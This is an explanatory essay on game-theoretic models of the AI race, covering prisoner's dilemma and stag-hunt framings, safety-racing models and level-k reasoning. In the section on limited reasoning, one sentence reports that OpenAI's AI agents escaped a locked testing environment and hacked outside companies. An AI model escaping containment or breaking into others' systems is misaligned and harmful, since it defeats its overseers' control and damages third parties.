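# Modelling the AI Race When Labs and Governments Reason Only a Few Steps Ahead

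## What it means to treat labs and governments as fully strategic

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable AI systems. Researchers often describe it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. During 2026, one game-theoretic argument spread well beyond researchers. It holds that no lab (a company developing frontier AI) can slow down alone, because its rivals would not slow down too.

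Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported a consensus among American AI leaders that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of AI companies, described "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down unilaterally. Anthropic used this argument to justify retreating from its earlier promise of safeguards whatever other developers did. The introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" in which one careful developer pauses, the others carry on, and the least careful set the pace. Donald Trump makes a similar argument about states, warning that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*.

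The race has few players. The main American labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five joined a White House meeting in September with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The US government is an unusual player because it can also change the labs' payoffs. The Chinese government and Chinese labs are on the other side.

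When people say that a lab "cannot" slow down, they mean that it would end up worse off than if it had kept going. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, grant that the labs could in theory slow down at any time. In a reply quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, a former Microsoft executive objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." The claim that slowing down would leave a lab worse off is partly a judgment about what the lab values and partly a forecast of what its rivals will do. It also assumes that the forecast would stay true after everyone had seen the lab slow down.

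### Pause or race

Two labs, A and B, each choose once whether to pause or race, without seeing the other's choice. The labs are the players, meaning the parties whose choices determine the outcome. A player's payoff is a number for how good it considers an outcome, counting everything it cares about, from revenue to human survival. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B races |
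|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. If A expects B to pause, A gets 4 from racing and 3 from pausing. If A expects B to race, A gets 2 from racing and 0 from pausing. Racing is the best reply either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Mutual racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the others' actual actions. Game theorists call this game the prisoner's dilemma, after a story of two suspects who each gain by informing on the other.

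In this game, Lab A's choice doesn't depend on what it expects Lab B to do, because A would race even if it were certain that B would pause. Someone who has the prisoner's dilemma in mind and says "we can't slow down because they wouldn't" is therefore giving the wrong reason.

Now swap two of the numbers, so that a mutual pause is worth 4 and racing against a pauser is worth 3.

| | B pauses | B races |
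|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each lab's best reply is to match the other's action, so neither action is dominant, and mutual pausing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria. A's choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only when *p* exceeds two thirds, so a lab that has no idea what its rival will do and assigns even odds will race.

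Pausing is harder to justify when a lab has more rivals. Suppose a lab has four rivals who decide independently, and a single racer would spoil the pause for everyone. The lab then needs to be about 90% sure that each rival will pause before pausing is its better choice.

If B sees A's choice before making its own, the stag hunt changes much more than the prisoner's dilemma does. In the prisoner's dilemma, B responds to a pause by racing, so A does not pause. In the stag hunt, B's best response to a pause is to pause too. If A works this out, it can safely pause first, as long as B can see the pause and responds sensibly.

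Labs also choose repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each lab pauses as long as the other does, and races forever after a breach. A lab that breaks the pause gets a payoff of 4 once and 2 in every later round, while a lab that keeps it gets 3 in every round. A lab does at least as well by pausing if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This condition is easy to meet in most industries, but hard if the first lab to break away may win permanently, as some people fear could happen with AI that builds its own successors.

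### Which game people have in mind

Commentators in 2026 nearly always called the AI race a "prisoner's dilemma", though their descriptions often fit the stag hunt just as well. Axios explained the dilemma by noting that everyone may be safer if all slow down, while a lab that slows alone risks defeat. Both games have those features. They differ in whether a lab that was sure its rival would pause would rather race or pause too, which Axios did not address. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Players need such assurance in a stag hunt, but it is useless in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that is sure its rival will pause still does best by racing.

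Some statements come closer to a ranking. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, whose first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and whose second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. That order matches a stag hunt, but Alexander does not run a lab, so his preferences don't show what OpenAI would do if Google stopped. The Next Web also quoted the economist Christian Catalini, who asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" He assumes that China would choose its best reply and that its best reply to a pause is to race. The second assumption is a claim about China's payoffs. It may be correct, but the question alone does not support it.

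A public call for a joint slowdown doesn't show whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because players in either game prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. The distinction matters because the two games need different remedies. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each lab, common limits among labs in democracies, and coordination between governments. Evaluators let rivals see whether a lab is keeping its word, which may be nearly enough in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody must also change the payoffs, for example by fining the lab that races, or the labs must be able to punish a breach in later rounds.

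### Three assumptions

A fully strategic player chooses best replies with correct beliefs about what rivals, who reason in the same way, will do. That packs together three assumptions:

1. The player chooses a best reply to its own beliefs.
2. Those beliefs are correct.
3. The player expects its rivals to reason as it does.

Each can fail while the other two hold, and the stag hunt shows how.

Suppose a lab puts the chance that its rival will pause at 80%. Pausing is worth 3.2 to the lab and racing is worth 2.8. The lab races anyway, because it has already booked the computers for the next training run and nobody wants to explain the cancellation to investors. Its beliefs may be sound, but it has failed to act on them. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suspects that this is common. He argues that a promise to pause if others do requires a company to act on ambiguous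 evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies tend not to do. He may well be right, though he does not support this with a count of cases.

Labs that reason flawlessly can still hold wrong beliefs about each other. Suppose both labs choose best replies, and each knows that the other does. Lab A expects both to pause, while lab B expects both to race. A pauses and gets 0, and B races and gets 3, when it could have had 4 by pausing. Neither lab made a mistake in logic, because the game has two equilibria and logic alone doesn't determine which one to expect. Pessimism can also be correct, since if both labs expect a race, both will race.

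The expectation that rivals reason alike is the easiest of the three to overlook. A lab might predict that its rival will race next year because the rival has raced every year so far. The prediction may be right, but a lab that reasons this way will never ask whether the rival races only because it expects the lab to race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have had a similar point in mind when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge can decide the outcome of a stag hunt, though it changes nothing in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

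Formal models of the AI race usually make all three assumptions. A boundedly strategic player also responds to rivals, but uses a limited or mistaken model of how they choose. In level-k models, each player gives a best reply to players exactly one level below. These models keep the first assumption and drop the third, and the second usually fails as a result.

### What limited reasoning is not

When a lab races and everyone ends up worse off, another explanation often fits the choice just as well as its leaders' failure to think far enough ahead.

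The lab may simply want different things. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he favors a slower pace. "Infeasible" is largely about other people, but "undesirable" is about payoffs, and a leader who thinks even a mutual halt is undesirable has reason to keep going however well he understands his rivals. A company may also not have a single set of aims. Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked the rival labs' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reported. Treating Meta as a single player in a payoff table assumes that one side of this disagreement prevails.

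The lab may instead lack information. Anthropic's policy includes commitments that depend on what competitors do, and the company concedes that it often will not know enough to tell whether the conditions hold. A player can lack this information and still be fully strategic, if it assigns probabilities to what its rival might be doing and chooses the best response given those probabilities.

Plain error is also different from limited strategic reasoning. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. This was a serious containment failure, but it is no evidence of how many steps ahead OpenAI thinks when it anticipates Anthropic's moves.

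Limited reasoning about rivals should produce a more specific pattern of mistakes, which come from skipping steps in the rival's reasoning and change when the rival's incentives change. Knowing only that a lab raced is not enough to identify this pattern. Experiments can provide better evidence because the researcher sets the payoffs and controls what each player knows.

### Which way rivals push each other

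Two labs' speeds are strategic complements if a lab wants to speed up when its rival does, and strategic substitutes if it wants to slow down instead. In the tables for the prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains 1 from racing rather than pausing against a pauser, and 2 against a racer. In the stag hunt, it gains −1 against a pauser and 2 against a racer. The gain is larger against a racer in both games, so both are games of complements, even though a lab in the prisoner's dilemma does best to race whatever its rival does.

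Changing one number in the first table makes the labs' choices substitutes. Suppose mutual racing gives each lab −1 instead of 2, because two labs cutting corners at once make a disaster likely. Racing is still the best reply to a pause, but the best reply to racing is now to pause and get 0. Each lab therefore wants to do the opposite of what it expects the other to do, which game theorists call a game of chicken.

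Safety practices can also be complements. When Anthropic loosened its commitments, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Amodei describes the same mechanism strengthening safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, but the mechanism is specific enough to check.

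The usual argument against slowing down alone often fails to distinguish between a rival that keeps its pace and one that speeds up in response. Anthropic warned in June that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers continued to advance, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Developers that merely continue are not responding to the slowdown, whereas a rival that speeds up to take advantage of it is treating the two speeds as substitutes, going faster because the other lab goes slower. A lab that overestimates its rival's speed will slow down if speeds are substitutes but speed up if they are complements, where each lab goes faster when the other does, so shallow reasoning does not necessarily make a race worse.

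### Racing, commitment and signaling

Three practical problems depend on how well labs and governments understand one another. One is racing, where each player chooses how fast to move based on what it expects the others to do.

A conditional commitment is a promise to act in a certain way if and only if others do the same. According to heise online's *Skynet scenario*, Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, which comes close to such a commitment. Fully strategic rivals would ask whether Anthropic would still want to keep its word once they had slowed down, and in the one-round prisoner's dilemma it would not. Rivals who think fewer steps ahead might believe the promise or ignore it.

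Signaling concerns what players infer from each other's words and acts. A costly signal conveys information because a different kind of sender would lose too much by sending it. OpenAI said in September that it would hold off on going public this year while it continued its safety work, as Huamani and Chan reported. The delay is a costly signal of concern about safety only if a lab without that concern would have lost too much by waiting. A lab with other reasons to wait could have made the same announcement. Appeals for restraint require even less sacrifice, and China called the American labs' appeal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A fully strategic lab would have anticipated that response, because before speaking it would have considered what a lab with no intention of slowing down would say, and whether Beijing could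 tell the two apart.

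## Models that assume fully strategic racers

Most formal models of AI races build on or challenge *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models how much safety a team would give up to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses only how careful to be and cannot pause.

### The basic model

The race has four steps:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
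2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. Precautions therefore cost speed.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

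Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Undercutting the leader is therefore worth just under *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to undercut as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses the smaller of Δ/*e* and 1.

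Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2, its rival has 0.9, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by enmity, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If it had chosen 0.8, the rival could have won with a safety level just under 0.5, and would have preferred that to the 0.4 it gets from losing. At 0.6, the rival gets 0.3 whether it wins or loses. With enmity of 1, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70%.

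The leader's choice depends on correctly predicting how far its rival will cut safety. In equilibrium, the rival's safety level is 0.3, which ties the scores, the leader wins the tie, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader wrongly expects the rival to keep every precaution, it will do the same. A rival who anticipates this will win with a safety level just under 0.7, so the chance of disaster falls to about 30%. If the leader instead expects the rival to drop every precaution, it will cut its own safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. The finding that enmity and a close race tempt teams to cut corners still holds in both cases.

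Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach the equilibrium without much foresight if each cut its safety "a little bit, then a little bit more" in response to the others. This gradual process is closer to evolutionary race models, in which players copy whatever has worked. It requires teams to see each other's precautions and to have time for many rounds of adjustment before one of them wins. Armstrong and colleagues mention a dynamic process as a possible refinement but solve directly for the equilibrium.

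### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these results for two teams with enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2:

| What the teams know | The winner's safety level | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Their own capability | Half the winner's capability | 33% |
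| Everyone's capability | The winner's lead, up to 1 | 42% |

A team that knows nothing has little to gain from lowering its safety. If it lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), which is 1 in this example. When capabilities are public, two teams with similar capabilities know they are close. The trailing team could then win for certain with a small cut in safety, so the leader has to cut first. In this example, the teams are close enough for this to happen three times out of four.

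Knowing nothing is always safest in this model. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and the maximum capability are low.

The danger of public knowledge also depends on the assumption that the slightest lead wins. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, let luck partly determine the winner. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning, and Armstrong's race is the extreme case. When capabilities become public, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut corners on safety. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races. In other races, public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge.

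They also assume that a losing lab's AI can do harm, so the loser's precautions matter too. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because labs that are behind take more risks and partly because each side relies on the other's caution.

A lab here needs correct beliefs to predict its rival's safety level from its rival's capability. Labs that misjudge how a close rival will react might not race to the bottom when they learn that they are close, or might do so when they are far apart. Public knowledge of capabilities could then be either safer or more dangerous than private knowledge. This matters for the proposal to give outside evaluators access to every lab, because an evaluator who confirms that a lab is keeping its word may also reveal how close the race is. The effect of decisiveness should be less sensitive to mistaken beliefs, because a lab that gains little speed by cutting corners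 has less reason to cut them whatever its rival does.

A race can become less dangerous as it gets closer, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can wait to understand the technology better, deploy a safer version, or deploy a more capable but riskier one. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance, avoids risky versions unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard takes the risk, and the shared danger falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this second laggard to a runner who is slightly behind and can win only by cutting a corner.

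The gamble makes sense only if the laggard is right that it would probably lose by waiting. If the leader is further from deploying than the laggard thinks, the laggard will gamble needlessly. Another of their results is that making a risky technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because states then deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone. This result hardly depends on beliefs about rivals, since a state could make that choice by looking only at its own risks.

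### More labs, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the structure of the industry affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives.

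They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below that size. According to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms.

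A firm might race toward something it expects to lose from "because other firms are racing," Dziuda told UChicago Harris. A catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This reasoning depends on what the firm believes about its rivals. A firm that thought all the others would stop would have no reason to go on, so firms would still race at an expected loss if they were too pessimistic about their rivals, but not if they were too optimistic. The effect of adding firms probably depends less on these beliefs, since a firm can count its rivals without knowing how they think.

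According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, which would make speeds strategic complements. Slowing down is the competitors' best reply in the model, but to choose it they must notice the commitment, believe it and work out that their interests have changed.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about a single lab's restraint. In the model, when one of three labs adopts the pace that would be best for all of them together, the other two slow down only part of the way toward that pace. Gan also applied the model to September's White House accord and found that the accord would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

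Gan assumes that three racing labs go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast. Gan calculates that a common rule would stretch the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Gan also works out why the labs don't slow down by themselves.

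At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk summed over the whole period) by 0.083. Impatience and the fact that each lab bears only part of the harm explain why a lab would forgo a reduction of only 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership, by setting the contest's strength so that racing at the assumed speed is an equilibrium.

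This method can't detect when labs misjudge one another. If labs raced at that speed partly because they overestimated their rivals, Gan's procedure would still attribute the whole difference to the prize. The direction of the result would still hold, since a lab that hopes to win a prize has some reason to hurry whatever it believes about its rivals, but the share of the race that Gan attributes to the contest might be wrong.

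### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

It seems natural that a large enough disaster would make everyone more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

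- **Deploying first:** π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- **Following:** −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With *I* = 10, π = 0.5 and *D* = 100, players deploy once AGI is worth more than 20, even though they expect a loss if it is worth less than 120. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the second threshold rises to 220 while the first stays at 20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

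The algebra is right, but the second payoff makes a strong assumption about the rival. A player that holds back faces the same risk of catastrophe only if the rival deploys instead, at the same level of safety. Tan states this assumption, calling the opponent's acceleration "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". If holding back meant that nobody deployed for a while, the player would compare deploying with a payoff of zero, and *D* would matter again. Tan's result therefore requires a player who is sure that the rival is about to move, though the rival need not be clever. If the player is wrong, it creates a danger it could have avoided.

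Tan relaxes the assumption of correct beliefs in one case, where each player thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, so at least one must be wrong. Being first then brings an extra benefit of *D* multiplied by the supposed difference in safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the example above, a player that thinks its AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance gets a premium of 10, which fully offsets the downside of deploying. Under these beliefs, a bigger catastrophe makes each player more eager to deploy. The limitations Tan lists include the assumption of two players who suffer equally from a catastrophe, but not the assumption that players are rational.

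*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because both states in its model can pause. Pausing is completely safe, while racing brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. The result depends on *C*, the harm from losing control of the AI relative to the benefit of winning safely.

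For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Whatever the other does, each state races if *C* is below about 1.6 and pauses if *C* is above about 8.9. Between these thresholds, each state does best by matching the other, as in the stag hunt. When one state is ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

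Each side needs correct beliefs about its rival only between the thresholds. Above 8.9, pausing is best whatever the rival does, so a moratorium would hold however wrong either side was about the other. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving toward this range, citing expert statements, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that people have become more worried, but not that any leader thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, or even twice as bad.

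They are also the most direct about the limits of assuming rationality. They say they "treat nations themselves as rational actors", although national decisions come from many people with their own incentives, and an election can favor a choice that harms the country in the long run. They add that states may disagree about the cost of losing control, although their model treats that cost as an objective fact.

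In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related case against modelling the race as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a state overestimates its gain if it counts only the advantage it would have over a passive rival. This argument depends on the rival watching and reacting, so it fails against one that would race anyway.

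### When slowing down is an equilibrium

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer that. Starting from these answers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh modelled when labs with such preferences would stop.

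*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster ends when both have stopped. Eventually the technology becomes so dangerous that a firm would stop even if its rival had already stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, either can safely stop first at this point because it knows the other will follow. Every equilibrium therefore ends the race by then.

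That conclusion requires common knowledge that both firms are rational, not just correct beliefs about what a rival will do next. Fudenberg and Koh relax this assumption in a special case where two rational firms would be willing to stop immediately, but each thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. If the firms have little confidence in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate confidence, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria. With high confidence, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Seeing a rival's decision sooner doesn't always help, because it also makes each firm more tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

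Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down without stopping for good. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to stay level with safety research. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how dangerous racing is. Its two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit falls as its rival's capability grows.

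With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, pacing can't last, because a firm can guarantee itself more by racing, whatever its rival does. Above 1, perpetual racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one happens depends on the firms' beliefs about each other.

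Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9. A leader that slows down until a rival determined to race catches up gets a payoff of 0.3396, against 0.3448 for racing straight away. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but this difference of less than 2% keeps the leader from trying. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because if a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, pacing may hold in this middle range only when the delay is short.

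*Racing to Ruin* does include an irrational rival, but an extreme one that never stops, whatever anyone else does. The rational firms know how likely they are to be facing this rival and respond without error. Neither model includes a rival that would gladly stop but hasn't worked out that others would follow.

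## Models of players who reason only a few steps

Economists developed level-k models in the 1990s to explain what people do in games they have never played. The usual example is a guessing game.

In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so nobody has a reason to guess higher. If everyone sees this, nobody has a reason to guess above 44, and so on down to 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. But groups playing for the first time typically average between 20 and 35, as Camerer, Ho and Chong report in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), so a player who works out the equilibrium and guesses 0 will usually lose.

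### Level-k

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) proposed that players start from a naive picture of the others and reason a few steps from there. Level-0 players ignore everyone else, and their guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that all the others are level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that all the others are level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. A level-*k* player guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which approaches 0 only as *k* grows without limit.

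Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players' Models of Other Players*, tested a similar theory in games where each player has three actions. The theory sorts players into types that differ in what they believe about other players and in how well they find the best choice given those beliefs. The experiment supported these types and rejected a type with correct beliefs about everyone else.

Level 0 matters even if nobody plays that way. In their survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) describe it as existing mainly in the minds of level-1 players, and in level-2 players' ideas about level-1 players. They also suspect that people stop after a few steps mainly because they doubt others will go further, not because they can't. The evidence is not conclusive, but if they are right, a lab full of excellent game theorists could still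 act like a level-2 player.

### The cognitive hierarchy

A level-5 player in this model is certain that everyone else is at exactly level 4, which is an odd thing for such a careful thinker to believe. Camerer and colleagues instead assume that each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution, where τ is the average depth of reasoning:

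*f*(*k*) = *e*^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!

Under this formula, there are τ/*k* times as many players at level *k* as at the level below. With τ = 1.5, level-1 players outnumber level-0 players by three to two, but there are half as many players at level 3 as at level 2. Camerer and colleagues chose a ratio that falls as *k* rises because each further step strains working memory more, so fewer people should take it.

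A player at level *k* believes that the share of the others at a lower level *h* is:

*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)]

The player therefore has the right proportions for the lower levels, but overlooks everyone who thinks as far ahead as it does, or further. With τ = 1.5, *f*(0) is 0.223 and *f*(1) is 0.335. A level-2 player then expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1, an example that Kader and Lee (2025) use in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. It expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so it guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7.

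| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 (average) | 50 (average) |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, even the players who reason the most steps never guess below about 22, because they account for the many others who reason only a few. The winning number is also about 22, so players who reason more deeply do better. If the same shares of players followed the level-k model, the winning number would be about 20, and level-2 players would beat those at levels 3 and 4, who overestimate how deeply the others reason.

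Camerer and colleagues found that an average depth of 1.5 steps fits many games, although the best estimate varies between groups. Assuming that depths follow a Poisson distribution is convenient, but Crawford and colleagues consider it too restrictive in some applications.

Players who reason only a few steps can still end up close to equilibrium. Suppose many firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for 30% of them. Entering is worth 1 if there is room and 0 if there isn't, and staying out is worth 0.5. Level-0 firms choose at random, so half of them enter. Level-1 firms expect half of all firms to enter, which is too many, so they stay out. Level-2 firms expect only 20% to enter, so they enter. Deeper firms expect level-2 firms to fill the gap, so they stay out. In total, 36% of firms enter, which is close to the equilibrium of 30%. Deeper players partly offset the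 mistakes of shallower ones because entry is a game of strategic substitutes. In the guessing game, which is a game of strategic complements, they follow shallower players part of the way instead.

The cognitive hierarchy also gives a definite prediction in a stag hunt, even though the game has two equilibria. Suppose each hunter gets 1 if everyone hunts the stag, 0.4 for hunting a hare, and 0 for hunting the stag when someone else doesn't. A level-1 hunter with one partner expects that partner to hunt the stag half the time, so the hunter chooses the stag, whose expected payoff of 0.5 is higher than 0.4. With two partners, the chance that both hunt the stag falls to 0.25, so the hunter chooses a hare. Higher-level hunters make the same choice as level 1 in both cases.

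### The trouble with level 0

A guess of 22.2 is a level-1 choice if level 0 is 33.3, a level-2 choice if level 0 is 50, and a level-3 choice if level 0 is 75. Researchers who choose level 0 after seeing the data can therefore find almost any depth of reasoning they like and make the model fit almost any behavior.

Nagel tested whether people start from 50 by changing the multiplier. If they do, guesses should cluster near 33 and 22 when the multiplier is two thirds, and near 67 and 89 when it is four thirds. If they start from 100 instead, everyone in the four-thirds game should stay at 100. In both games, first-round guesses clustered near the numbers predicted by a start from 50.

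Most games have no such obvious midpoint. In *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?* (2014), Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden showed players rows of labelled boxes in which one label stood out, such as "love" beside "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Both players won by choosing the same box in some games and different boxes in others. In a third kind of game, a seeker tried to choose the same box as a hider, who tried to avoid a match. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues assumed that level-0 players, who ignore strategy, would choose the same way in every game.

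Players who were trying to match each other chose the odd box 79% of the time when there were four boxes. If level-k theory holds, level 0 must favor that box too. Level-1 seekers should then choose it, and so should level-2 players who are trying to differ from each other, level-3 hiders, and level-4 players in all three roles. Averaged over these roles, players should choose the odd box at least a third of the time. They did so 22% of the time with four boxes and 16% with eight. Allowing for mistakes lowers the predicted minimums only to 31% and 28%.

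Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also examined an earlier level-k model that seemed to explain a surprising pattern in hide-and-seek. They calculated that plausible versions of the model could have produced seven of the 18 possible patterns, so a good fit was weak evidence for the model.

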